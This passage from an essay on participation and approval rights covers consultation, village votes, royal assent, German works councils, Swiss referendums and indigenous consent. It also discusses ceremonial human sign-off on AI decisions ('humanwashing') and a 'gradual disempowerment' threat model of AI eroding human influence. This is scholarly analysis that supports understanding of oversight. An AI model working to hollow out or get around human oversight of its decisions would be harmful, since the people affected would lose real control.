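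The difference between speaking before and after a decision also gives organisations a motive to mislead people. If people rate a procedure as fairer when they think the decision is still open, an official who has already made up her mind can make the procedure seem fairer by hearing them before she announces her decision and not telling them she has already made it.

She also takes a risk, because people who suspect that nobody listened can end up angrier than if nobody had asked. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described this "frustration effect" in the late 1970s, in experiments on unfair pay. Participants who had voiced an opinion could be more dissatisfied than those who had no voice, particularly once they learned that others also thought the result unfair. People who have explained what is wrong and see no change can no longer assume that the decision-maker didn't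 know.

Outside the laboratory, having a say also takes people's time. Arnstein quoted a woman in a poor neighbourhood who was tired of attitude surveys. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," she said, except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her washing didn't get done. Residents of some neighbourhoods had begun demanding a fee for interviews, which seems reasonable when consultation mainly benefits the people running it.

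In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on fair procedures, MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". People care a lot about how others reach a decision, even one that goes against them. This helps governments keep the cooperation of people who lose, but it also leaves those people open to manipulation. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 claims, and half of the claimants appeal and win, so that 50 errors remain. The agency then adds a friendly hearing that never changes a decision. If only 30 claimants now appeal, because the rest feel that the agency has treated them fairly, 70 errors remain, and the claimants as a group are worse off even though they are more satisfied.

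### Votes in 49 Indonesian villages

A village without a road or a water supply has much more at stake in getting one than anyone has in a laboratory task. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, ran an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying to a government programme for such projects. Each village put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by direct vote and 32 to choose at meetings, as the programme normally did. In both groups, hamlet meetings drew up the list of possible projects, so the experiment changed only how the village made the final choice.

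The meetings drew an average of about 48 people, mostly officials or representatives, from villages with an average population of 2,200. In the other villages, an average of 807 people voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible. Yet the two groups of villages chose the same types of general project. Voting had more effect on the women's proposals, which were more likely to be for projects in poorer hamlets where villagers voted than where they held meetings.

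The share of villagers who were satisfied with the programme was 13 percentage points higher in the villages that voted, and the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 points higher. These differences hardly changed when Olken allowed for the type of project and whether it would be in the respondent's own hamlet. On the women's proposals, only women voted, and they were the only ones who were more satisfied. Villagers gave these answers before anyone knew which projects would receive money. Delegates from several villages later funded 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the women's.

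The project with the most votes became the village's proposal, so the villagers together controlled the choice from the list, even though each had almost no chance of deciding it alone. They may have been pleased to have this power, although they used it much as their representatives would have done. The experiment compares a decision by many people with a decision by a few, so it is better evidence that people like wider participation than that they like participation without power.

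A vote can also change what a leader must offer to get the same project. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to send the money to a hamlet whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned that there would be a vote instead, he persuaded another hamlet to back that project by promising to lobby for a road there later, and he got the project he wanted. Olken found no general pattern of such deals, so they cannot explain why villagers in general were more satisfied. The case still illustrates how voters can have power without changing the outcome, just as an approver can influence a proposer who anticipates her refusal.

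### A forecast that people can change by two points

A small amount of influence can make people much more willing to accept a machine's judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked people to predict how well school students had done in a standardised mathematics test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own judgement or a statistical model that the researchers told them was imperfect.

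In one of the experiments, fewer than half of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but about 70 per cent chose it when they could adjust each prediction slightly. Being able to move a prediction by ten points on a 100-point scale, rather than two, made hardly any difference.

This is a very narrow right to amend. If the model predicted 40 for a student who scored 70, the participant could raise the prediction to 42 at most. The researchers stated the limit openly, so participants knew how much control they had. Participants also benefited from being more willing to use the model, because it generally predicted better than they did.

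Someone introducing a bad model could use the same technique. Suppose officials resist an AI system that drafts benefit decisions, and the agency then lets them change any award by 2 per cent. They may become much more willing to sign the drafts. This does not help a claimant whom the system has wrongly refused, because changing an award of zero by 2 per cent leaves it at zero. The officials' comfort is useful only if the drafts are good, and it may make them less inclined to check whether they are.

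### Bagehot and the royal assent

In Britain, a bill that has passed through Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. In law this is a complete veto, but no monarch has used it since 1708, when Queen Anne refused a bill to organise a militia in Scotland. Even she acted on the advice of her ministers, who feared that the militia might prove disloyal as a French fleet was on its way to Scotland. The constitution still requires royal assent, but it has become ceremonial, and nobody expects the monarch to withhold it.

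The journalist Walter Bagehot explained the use of such formalities in *The English Constitution* (1867). He distinguished the "dignified" parts of the constitution, such as Queen Victoria, which win people's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, such as the cabinet, which govern. Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both houses of Parliament sent it to her. But he thought her very useful, because she attracted a loyalty that a committee of politicians could not have, and the government drew on it. He also credited her with the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. A citizens' committee with the same rights would stand on the consultation or placation rung.

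A role that confers respect and legitimacy but does not determine outcomes can be called dignified tokenism. The two benefits can go to different people, as when the monarch receives the respect and the politicians who made the law receive the legitimacy.

The monarch's ceremonial assent does little harm in Britain because nobody relies on it to stop a bad law. Members of Parliament debate each bill, and voters can remove them. With AI decisions, however, an organisation may present the human signature as the safeguard. If an official signs ceremonially and nobody else checks the AI's drafts, no human controls the decisions.

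The monarchy is also an odd model for people who never had power. Royal assent became a formality as monarchs lost power to politicians, but the monarch kept a palace and a secure income. Arnstein's have-nots were given a form of participation while the existing powerholders kept the power. Respect may be enough for someone who needs nothing from the decision, but someone claiming a benefit also needs to receive it.

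### Children, patients and river catchments

Laura Lundy, a scholar of children's rights, offers a more practical defence of weak participation in *In Defence of Tokenism?* (2018). The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to express their views on matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views due weight. Lundy worries that adults will use the fear of tokenism as a reason not to ask children at all. She thinks an imperfect process is at least a start, and that children and adults may both learn from it how to do better. She still wants adults who collect children's views to tell them promptly, fully and in a friendly way what became of those views, and to follow up later.

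Arnstein also accepted consultation as a step towards something more, but she called it a sham if it went no further. On Lundy's reasoning, it may still be better than silence. Lundy's case is strongest when the only alternative to a weak consultation is none at all. An agency that could let claimants vote on its rules, but offers them a comment form instead, cannot defend the form by pointing out that some agencies ask nobody.

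Weak participation can also lead to power in ways its organisers did not intend. After the show of hands about the health clinic, and a long history of similar meetings, residents of New Haven became so suspicious that they demanded control of the programme. Their frustration helped them because they were organised enough to act on it. A less organised neighbourhood might have stopped attending.

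Other critics reject control as the measure of all participation. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum do so for health services in their 2006 article *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement*. Patients know things that doctors may not, such as how a treatment affects their daily lives, and sharing this knowledge can improve a service even if the doctors still decide. Patients also differ from one another, so giving control to those who join a committee could harm those who do not. Tritter and McCallum prefer the image of a mosaic, in which many kinds of involvement fit together, to a ladder with citizen control at the top. Fung similarly objects that consultation is sometimes the right arrangement.

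Kevin Collins and Ray Ison go further in *Jumping off Arnstein's Ladder*, their 2009 article on adapting to climate change. In their view, using the ladder means assuming that people already know what the problem is and who has a stake in it, and that only power remains to be shared out. People who manage a river catchment often disagree about what the problem is. A farmer may see a water shortage where a conservationist sees habitat loss. Collins and Ison therefore treat participation as "social learning", in which people work out together what is wrong and may take on new roles in the process.

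Arnstein's own example from Denver supports these critics. Residents there explained why they used expensive shops, and they got credit institutions instead of consumer education without needing a veto. But the planners wanted to help them and had only misunderstood what they needed. Spanish officials who faced a challenge to their existing policy were less receptive. Learning can therefore replace power, but it does so poorly unless the people who decide share the aims of those who speak. An agency that saves money by refusing claims may still refuse claimants who explain their circumstances perfectly.

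An official who reviews an AI system's drafts but cannot change the system may notice that it keeps misclassifying foster children as lodgers. If she tells the developers and they correct the fault, she has done more for claimants than she could by returning the drafts one at a time. But if the agency likes the savings from the mistake, it will probably ignore her advice.

### The charge of humanwashing

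Organisations can also gain from a human role that achieves nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises people who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. The name comes from greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. In humanwashing, writers and commentators as well as companies describe a system in the best possible light and leave out its uncomfortable aspects.

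The phrase "in the loop" combines two ideas that some writers think people should keep apart. In the control loop of a remotely operated machine, information flows from the machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to its moving parts. A human operator can be part of this loop. But someone who asks a friend to keep her "in the loop" is asking for news, and normally nobody expects her to act on it. On Arnstein's ladder, this second meaning corresponds to informing. A company can therefore say truthfully that an employee is in the loop, because she receives the system's decisions, and let customers assume that she controls them.

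Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive for vague descriptions. A proposed European directive on liability for AI, which the EU has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have benefited from mentioning a human without explaining what that person did.

A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies suggests that adding a human may not help. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations gained in tasks that involved creating something but lost in those that involved making a decision. Where the AI system was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse, so a human check may become less useful as the systems improve. This is a strict comparison, since a combination can do worse than the AI system and still do better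 than the person alone. An average can also obscure the value of a reviewer who adds many small errors but prevents a rare disaster.

Wilson and colleagues advise people who hear the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether any work supports the claim. If the human has no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. This is a good rule for judging a company's advertising, but it could count against an approver who never refuses because the people who configure the system have already removed whatever she would reject. It could also miss the problem when someone has an obvious effect by overruling the system when it is right. The article is an argument about language, so it does not establish how common humanwashing is. The researchers plan surveys and workplace observation to find out what humans in these roles do.

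Arnstein made a similar charge against consultation. She wrote that citizens had only "participated in participation", while the powerholders had evidence that they had "gone through the required motions". Her citizens at least took part in the ritual, whereas Wilson and colleagues note that people rarely describe the subjects of an AI decision as "in the loop". A claimant may therefore not receive even the respect that dignified tokenism offers, because that respect goes to the official who signs the decision.

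### Participants who think that they decide

The defence of tokenism holds for people who understand how little influence they have. The students who spoke after the experimenter had set their goal knew the goal would not change, and they still thought the procedure fairer than one with no hearing. An official can honestly offer a claimant the same thing by saying, "The decision is final, but I would like to hear your view and will pass it on."

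The neighbourhood council members who signed for the service centre did not have this understanding. In a survey in the weeks before the opening, they would probably have said they were very satisfied. But they did not know what the centre would really do, or that the building contractor was the mayor's brother-in-law, so it would be perverse to count their satisfaction in favour of the process.

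The difference suggests judging a role without power by whether people would still accept it if they knew what had happened to earlier participants' advice. A Spanish town could tell residents that towns like it carry out about a third of proposals in full, and that cheap proposals officials already support are the most likely to succeed. Many residents would probably still come, and those with an expensive or unwelcome idea might put their effort into a campaign instead. The neighbourhood council probably would not have signed if it had known what the centre would do. Many employees would hesitate to sign off on a queue of AI proposals if the employer admitted that it expected no refusals and would hold them responsible for errors. Some would accept because they needed the job, so willingness alone does not make such a role fair.

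Bagehot might have found this too strict. He believed the monarchy worked partly because many people thought the Queen governed, and he warned against letting in "daylight upon magic". But it is now common knowledge that the monarch does not choose Britain's laws, and the ceremony has survived. A role can evidently keep its dignity even when everybody knows it has no power.

When an approval is ceremonial, everyone it affects needs to know that, including people who are not present. Suppose an official presents citizenship certificates to applicants whose files software has checked and approved. She and the new citizens know that her role is ceremonial, and the handshake may mean a great deal to them. Now suppose that she also signs the refusals as a formality, and that each letter says an officer has considered the case. She knows her signature is a formality, but the rejected applicant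 does not, and he may decide against an appeal because he thinks somebody has already looked at his file. If the letter said that software had made the decision and an official had signed it unread, the agency would lose some of its legitimacy, and he would have a good reason to ask for a review.

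## Which approval rights have given ordinary people real power, and have they lasted?

A rejected applicant can ask for a review only after the agency has decided, and the agency's own staff usually carry it out. Some people outside the deciding body have a stronger right, because they can stop a decision from taking effect. German employees have this right over monitoring technology through their works councils. Swiss voters have it over new federal laws, and indigenous peoples claim it over projects on their land. These groups accept or refuse a whole rule, system or project, often before it has affected anyone, whereas an official or a user approves AI decisions one at a time.

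### Works councils and software that can monitor staff

A works council is a body that employees of a German workplace elect to represent them. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* lists matters on which the employer can act only if the council agrees, including working hours, holiday policy and technical devices for monitoring staff. Germans call this right co-determination.

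The law covers equipment "intended" for monitoring, but according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), the Federal Labour Court has long held that the equipment only has to be suitable for it. The council therefore does not have to show that the employer wants to monitor anybody. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the right extends to most AI systems that an employer installs. In *Dauerbrenner Software vs. Mitbestimmung*, the law firm Luther takes the employers' side, complaining that every piece of software now counts as a monitoring device and that some councils obstruct on principle.

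If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the matter to an arbitration board. Each side appoints half of the members, and a neutral chair breaks ties. The board's decision binds both sides, so a council's refusal may do no more than delay the software.

Arbitration can leave a council worse off than a simple veto would. Suppose monitoring can range from 0 to 100 and is now at 0. The employer wants 80 and the council wants 20. With a simple veto, the council would accept anything up to 40, which is as far from 20 as 0 is. But if both sides expect the arbitration board to choose 50, the employer can insist on 50. The board helps employees more when the existing situation is bad. A council can ask it to change a shift pattern that disrupts everyone's weekends, whereas a veto over new proposals would leave the old pattern in place.

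Councils can initiate measures on many subjects, but not on monitoring technology. Noerr reports that the Federal Labour Court treats the council's right in this area as defensive. If an employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how, but it cannot use the right to demand a system the employer does not want. It does have something close to a right to amend. The two sides usually settle a program's details in a written agreement, after negotiations that typically take months, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025).

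Councils also have a right to expert help, which Arnstein's residents mostly lacked. Ogletree Deakins' *Germany's Works Constitution Act* describes a reform that took effect on 18 June 2021 and was meant to make the councils' work easier. Since then, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert whenever it must assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer must pay for the expert, as Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes, and must give the council the necessary documents throughout the project. The council still has to agree with the employer on which expert to use and the fee, or go to court. That falls short of Arnstein's condition that citizens hire and fire their own technicians, but it is much better than relying on the employer's staff to explain the AI.

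### A ChatGPT account that did not belong to the employer

The Hamburg labour court ruled on a works council's objection to ChatGPT in January 2024. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, call it the first such decision. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global manufacturer of medical technology had let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through private accounts and at their own expense. It also published guidelines on the intranet. The works council for the whole group asked the court to prohibit the use of the tools and have the guidelines removed.

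The court refused. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) gives three main reasons: the employer had not installed ChatGPT on its devices, employees used their own accounts, and an agreement with the council already covered web browsers. An employer cannot easily monitor people through private accounts if it cannot see what they type.

The court's reading of the monitoring rule is reasonable, but employees may also worry about whether AI will take over their tasks or who will be blamed when it makes a mistake. A council's veto over monitoring devices does not directly address either worry. An employer could also avoid the veto by encouraging employees to use private accounts, though it would then lose control over what happens to its data. If it bought company accounts and could log their use, the veto would probably apply. The ruling was also preliminary and came from a lower court,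 so other judges may rule differently.

Later rulings have limited what co-determination covers and who can use it. The regional labour court in Hesse held that an employer does not need the council's agreement on data protection in IT systems as such. GÖRG welcomes this because employers and councils usually argue about data protection. On 28 January 2026, the Federal Labour Court decided three cases about platform work, such as delivering food by bicycle. Employees who get their instructions from an app have more reason than most to want a say over software, but the court held that they cannot elect a separate works council if they work far apart and have no management structure of their own (Buse's *BAG on platform work*). They may belong to the electorate of a larger unit, but its council may sit in another city.

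Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed studies of worker representation in the running of companies, including seats on boards. They found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, though the evidence leaves room for moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. They also examined co-determination reforms in various countries between the 1960s and the 2010s and found no effect on the economy as a whole or on the quality of industrial relations. They offer three explanations: that these laws give workers little authority, that countries with such laws already had a good deal of informal worker influence, and that the laws may interact with unions and collective bargaining.

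These averages are evidence that the councils neither transform workplaces nor ruin companies. They don't show whether a council stopped managers from reading keystroke logs, which might matter a great deal to staff without changing their wages.

Employers nevertheless want to restrict the right. In September 2026, their national association asked for employers to be able to make provisional decisions alone in urgent cases (dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026)). A regional association wants co-determination to apply only if the employer actually uses a system for monitoring, and wants councils to give their first reasoned response within two weeks (Südwesttextil's *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren* (2026)). In July, the governing parties had already promised to make it faster and simpler to introduce software, in line with the councils' existing rights, and had asked employers and unions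 for proposals (Mondaq's *Koalitionspaket Juli 2026* (2026)).

Cosimo-Damiano Quinto, interviewed in junge Welt's *Was bedeuten die Regierungspläne?*, thinks this right is the last thing that makes companies negotiate seriously over their AI plans. He wants councils to have a say while a system is still being planned, when it is easiest to change. The labour bill that the cabinet approved in November, as dpa-AFX's *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs* describes it, leaves the right unchanged but would let employers hire people on fixed-term contracts for four years, instead of two, without giving a reason. Quinto expects few people on such contracts to stand in the next regular council elections, in 2030, for fear of losing their jobs, so the bill could weaken the councils even though they would keep their veto.

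### The Swiss optional referendum

Since 1874, Swiss voters have been able to challenge laws that their parliament adopts or amends (Swissinfo). If 50,000 of them sign a request within 100 days of a law's publication, or if eight cantons ask, the law goes to a popular vote. It normally cannot take effect before the vote. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes a European legal commission's view that this timing helps opponents, because people are more willing to reject a law they have not yet seen in operation.

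A simple majority of the votes cast decides, and if it rejects the new law, the old one stays in place. Voters cannot amend the text, but since 1891 they have had a separate right to propose changes to the constitution. A proposal now needs 100,000 signatures to go to a popular vote.

Any Swiss voter can start a referendum, and signatures gathered by opposing political camps count together (ch.ch's *How is a referendum launched?*). The threshold is now 50,000 signatures, less than 1 per cent of about five and a half million voters. It was 30,000 until 1977 (socialreport.ch's *Initiated referenda*). Campaigners have 100 days, so they need an average of 500 valid signatures a day, which gives parties, unions and business associations a large advantage over individuals. The state does not pay for campaigners' advisers, but before the vote it sends everyone a booklet containing both its own arguments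 and the opponents'.

Swiss voters have used the optional referendum to considerable effect. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) lists 209 of these votes up to March 2024, and its figures indicate that voters accepted 58 per cent of the challenged laws and rejected nearly 90. Political scientists commonly estimate that opponents challenge about 7 per cent of eligible laws, which would mean that voters reject about 3 per cent of all eligible laws. On 27 September 2020, according to the Office's *Popular votes*, voters accepted a change to the law on compensation for lost earnings but rejected changes to the laws on federal income tax and hunting. The hunting law failed with 48.1 per cent of the vote, although majorities in 15 of the 26 cantons supported it.

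When Swiss voters reject a law, Parliament often proposes a different version. In March 2021, 64 per cent voted against a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identity cards. Parliament returned with a version in which the state issues the cards, and voters narrowly accepted it in September 2025. Voters had no right to amend the first law, but by rejecting it they got Parliament to remove the feature that opponents had objected to most. Parliament does not always make such concessions. After voters rejected a hunting law that made it easier to shoot wolves, Parliament passed another in 2022 that also did so, and this one took effect without a vote.

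Parliament can make a law harder to refuse by putting something popular in it. After voters rejected a corporate tax reform in 2017, parliament combined a revised version with extra money for the state pension scheme, and two-thirds of voters accepted the package in 2019. The pension money was a real gain for its supporters, but those who wanted it without the tax changes could not vote for that, just as New Haven residents could vote only on what was put to them.

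The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum has most of its effect before parliament votes. The government sends its drafts to the cantons, parties and interest groups for comment, and has good reason to remove anything that might provoke a group able to collect the signatures for a referendum. Because of this effect, known as the rule of anticipated reactions, the 3 per cent is a poor measure of the voters' influence. The threat of a referendum can also change who governs. The Catholic Conservatives, then in opposition, used referendums repeatedly against the ruling Radicals in the 1880s. In December 1891, after voters had rejected the government's plan to buy a railway, the Radicals conceded the Catholic Conservatives their first seat in the federal government.

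This influence is unequal, and a public veto can protect its holders against the government while leaving others with no say. A farmers' association that can threaten a referendum may win a concession in a draft law, while unorganised people who dislike the same clause may not hear of it until the law is finished. About a quarter of the population are foreign nationals and cannot vote federally. Women could not vote federally until 1971, twelve years after two-thirds of male voters had rejected women's suffrage.

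### Consent or consultation on indigenous land

Free, prior and informed consent means that an indigenous people agrees to a project without coercion, before it begins and with adequate information. It is disputed whether they may refuse. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, requires states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws that may affect them, and uses similar words about projects on their land. Law for Breakfast's *Things You Probably Don't Know About UNDRIP, and Why They Matter* argues that this wording requires less than consent, since the Declaration uses stricter wording elsewhere.

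The UN Special Rapporteur took a similar view, describing consent as the aim of consultation and saying that the duty to seek it should not be regarded as a "veto power", according to Torys' *The Principles of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2016). Americas Quarterly reads the Declaration, which is not legally binding, as including a right to reject projects. The magazine finds no clear veto in the International Labour Organization's older Convention 169, which binds the states that have ratified it.

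Even the Convention's firmest clause has an exception. *The Right to Veto or Emphasising Adequate Decision-Making Processes?* (2016) quotes the clause's first sentence, under which a state may relocate people "only with their free and informed consent". The next sentence allows a state that cannot obtain consent to go ahead after a proper legal procedure in which the people can be heard. Doyle recounts in *The evolving duty to consult and obtain free prior and informed consent* that Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand all voted against the Declaration in 2007 and gave its provisions on consent as one of their reasons. All four later endorsed it.

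In the dispute over Canada's Trans Mountain pipeline, the courts interpreted indigenous peoples' rights as requiring consultation but not consent. In August 2018, a federal court cancelled the approval of the pipeline's expansion, partly because officials had recorded the objections of indigenous peoples without engaging with them properly. The government, which by then owned the pipeline, consulted them again and approved the expansion a second time in 2019. Several First Nations challenged the new approval, but the court ruled in 2020 that the consultation was adequate and that the law gave them no veto. Most of the other affected indigenous groups supported the expansion or did not oppose it. The larger pipeline opened in 2024.

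Villagers' refusal of a mine did hold in the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India, where the company Vedanta wanted bauxite for a nearby refinery. The Dongria Kondh, who live there, regard the hills as the home of their deity. In 2013, India's Supreme Court told village assemblies to decide whether the mine would violate their religious and community rights. The state government, which supported the mine, selected only 12 of more than 100 villages to take part. All 12 rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014. Two years later, the court turned down a request from the state mining company to reopen the matter. The villages' right came from an Indian law on forest dwellers, not from the UN Declaration, but it let them block the mine, as the stronger reading of consent would.

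Refusing suited the villagers because it left them with the hills they wanted to keep. A community that needs jobs or a clinic may find it much harder to reject a mine that comes with both. It can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as a share of the revenue, but a right to consent to other people's projects doesn't let it propose its own. The right also doesn't guarantee money for advisers. The Dongria Kondh had help from lawyers and international campaigners, but many communities first learn about a mine from the company that wants to dig it.

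In *The Operationalization of the Principle of Free, Prior and Informed Consent*, Iseli compares a duty to obtain consent with a duty to consult in Colombia and prefers the duty to obtain consent. The comparison between Canada and India supports her view, at least for people who want a project stopped. In Canada, winning in court got the First Nations another round of consultation, while in India it let the villages decide.

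### Do institutions listen because they need people?

The power of an approval right may depend on whether those in power need the people who hold it, as well as on its legal wording. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Economies and states also need people to run them, so they have to keep their populations reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper cites Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped to make states more responsive. Its contrasting example is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens.

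They expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence if it can replace most human labour. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies loses less by displeasing voters, and one with automated police and armed forces has less reason to fear that officers will refuse orders. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to propose, write and interpret laws. Firms and states that insisted on human decisions could fall behind those that didn't. The effects might also reinforce one another, because companies that gain economic power can use it to change the law.

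By this argument, an approval right is worth most when ignoring its holder has serious consequences. Philadelphia's council fits this pattern, because it lost its place once the city no longer needed its signature. Royal assent does too, since the monarch has full legal power to refuse it but no political power to do so.

The argument is a forecast, however, and depends on AI replacing people on a scale that has not happened yet. There are also historical exceptions. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that people may keep their influence if they secure it while others still need them.

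Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of this kind for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes provoke countermovements, and an institution can be hard to undo once others have adapted to it. Jedlička argues that resistance makes futures other than steady decline possible, though he does not predict that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could also make resistance harder, since a state might use it to predict and suppress protest.

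### What has kept the three rights alive

The Swiss referendum is the best evidence that legal entrenchment can work. It is in the constitution, so parliament cannot abolish it or raise the signature threshold without a popular vote. Voters approved the 1977 increase in the threshold. Their power to refuse a law does not directly depend on anybody needing their labour.

But entrenchment alone did not protect the right. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, parliament repeatedly declared its measures urgent, which let them take effect without a referendum, and it continued to use emergency powers after the war. Campaigners used the right of initiative to propose a constitutional limit on this practice. The government and parliament opposed it, but 50.7 per cent of voters accepted it in September 1949. Without the right of initiative, voters could not have restored their veto themselves.

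Works councils suggest that law alone may not be enough. Employees have had a veto over monitoring technology since 1972, and the courts have interpreted it generously. Yet only 7 per cent of establishments, mainly large firms, now have a works council, according to a study by an institute close to the employers, cited by dpa-AFX. Councils represented half of private-sector employees in 1996 and represent only a third today. This decline could happen without Parliament repealing anything because a council exists only where employees elect one.

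AI could reduce the number further in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. German law allows a works council only in an establishment with at least five permanent employees who can vote. A council can bargain over redundancies but usually cannot forbid them. If a company with 30 staff replaced 26 of them with AI systems, the remaining four would have no council, and so no veto over the next system, even though the law had not changed.

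Organised employees can slow this down. A union can help them set up a council, train its members and pay for a lawyer. Organisation also mattered in Fresno, California, where Karner and colleagues studied participatory budgeting. Kyle Miller describes their study in the American Planning Association's *The View From Arnstein's Ladder*. Officials first filled the steering committee with the former mayor, council members and other professionals, and confined projects to within a mile of a planned railway station. Residents complained, and the city admitted community activists to the committee. The committee could then allocate money, but the mayor and other powerful people kept final approval. Karner and colleagues think real control requires communities to choose their own leaders, who then set their own strategy. Miller doubts that communities can ever have control while the government decides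 what counts as participation.

The history of indigenous peoples gives some support to both sides. In the eighteenth century, Britain needed indigenous nations in North America as military allies and trading partners, and it made treaties with them. After the War of 1812 it needed them less, and its policy turned towards settling their land. For well over a century, governments often ignored the treaties. But the treaties survived on paper, and since the 1980s Canadian courts have used them and a new clause in the constitution to establish the duty to consult. Legal commitments can evidently become useful again after a long period without bargaining power, though this came too late for the generations who had lost their land.

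The Dongria Kondh's leverage came from their land, which the mining company needed, rather than from their labour. The law let them refuse, all 12 villages united in doing so, and their allies made the dispute known abroad. Vedanta could also get bauxite elsewhere, so the refusal did not force the refinery to close. It is unclear whether a court would have protected the villages, or the government would have obeyed it, if the hills had held India's only supply of something the country badly needed.

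None of the three rights shows what happens when people also rely on AI to understand a proposal. A Swiss voter could use an AI system to find a harmful clause in a long law, and a works council could use one to check the employer's claims about new software. This could help groups that cannot afford experts. But if voters and parliament used systems from the same company, a single fault could cause both to miss the clause. People can also hand over the decision themselves, as users do when they give an AI agent standing permission to act. Even where a constitution stops parliament from taking away the referendum, voters may vote on a law without reading it.
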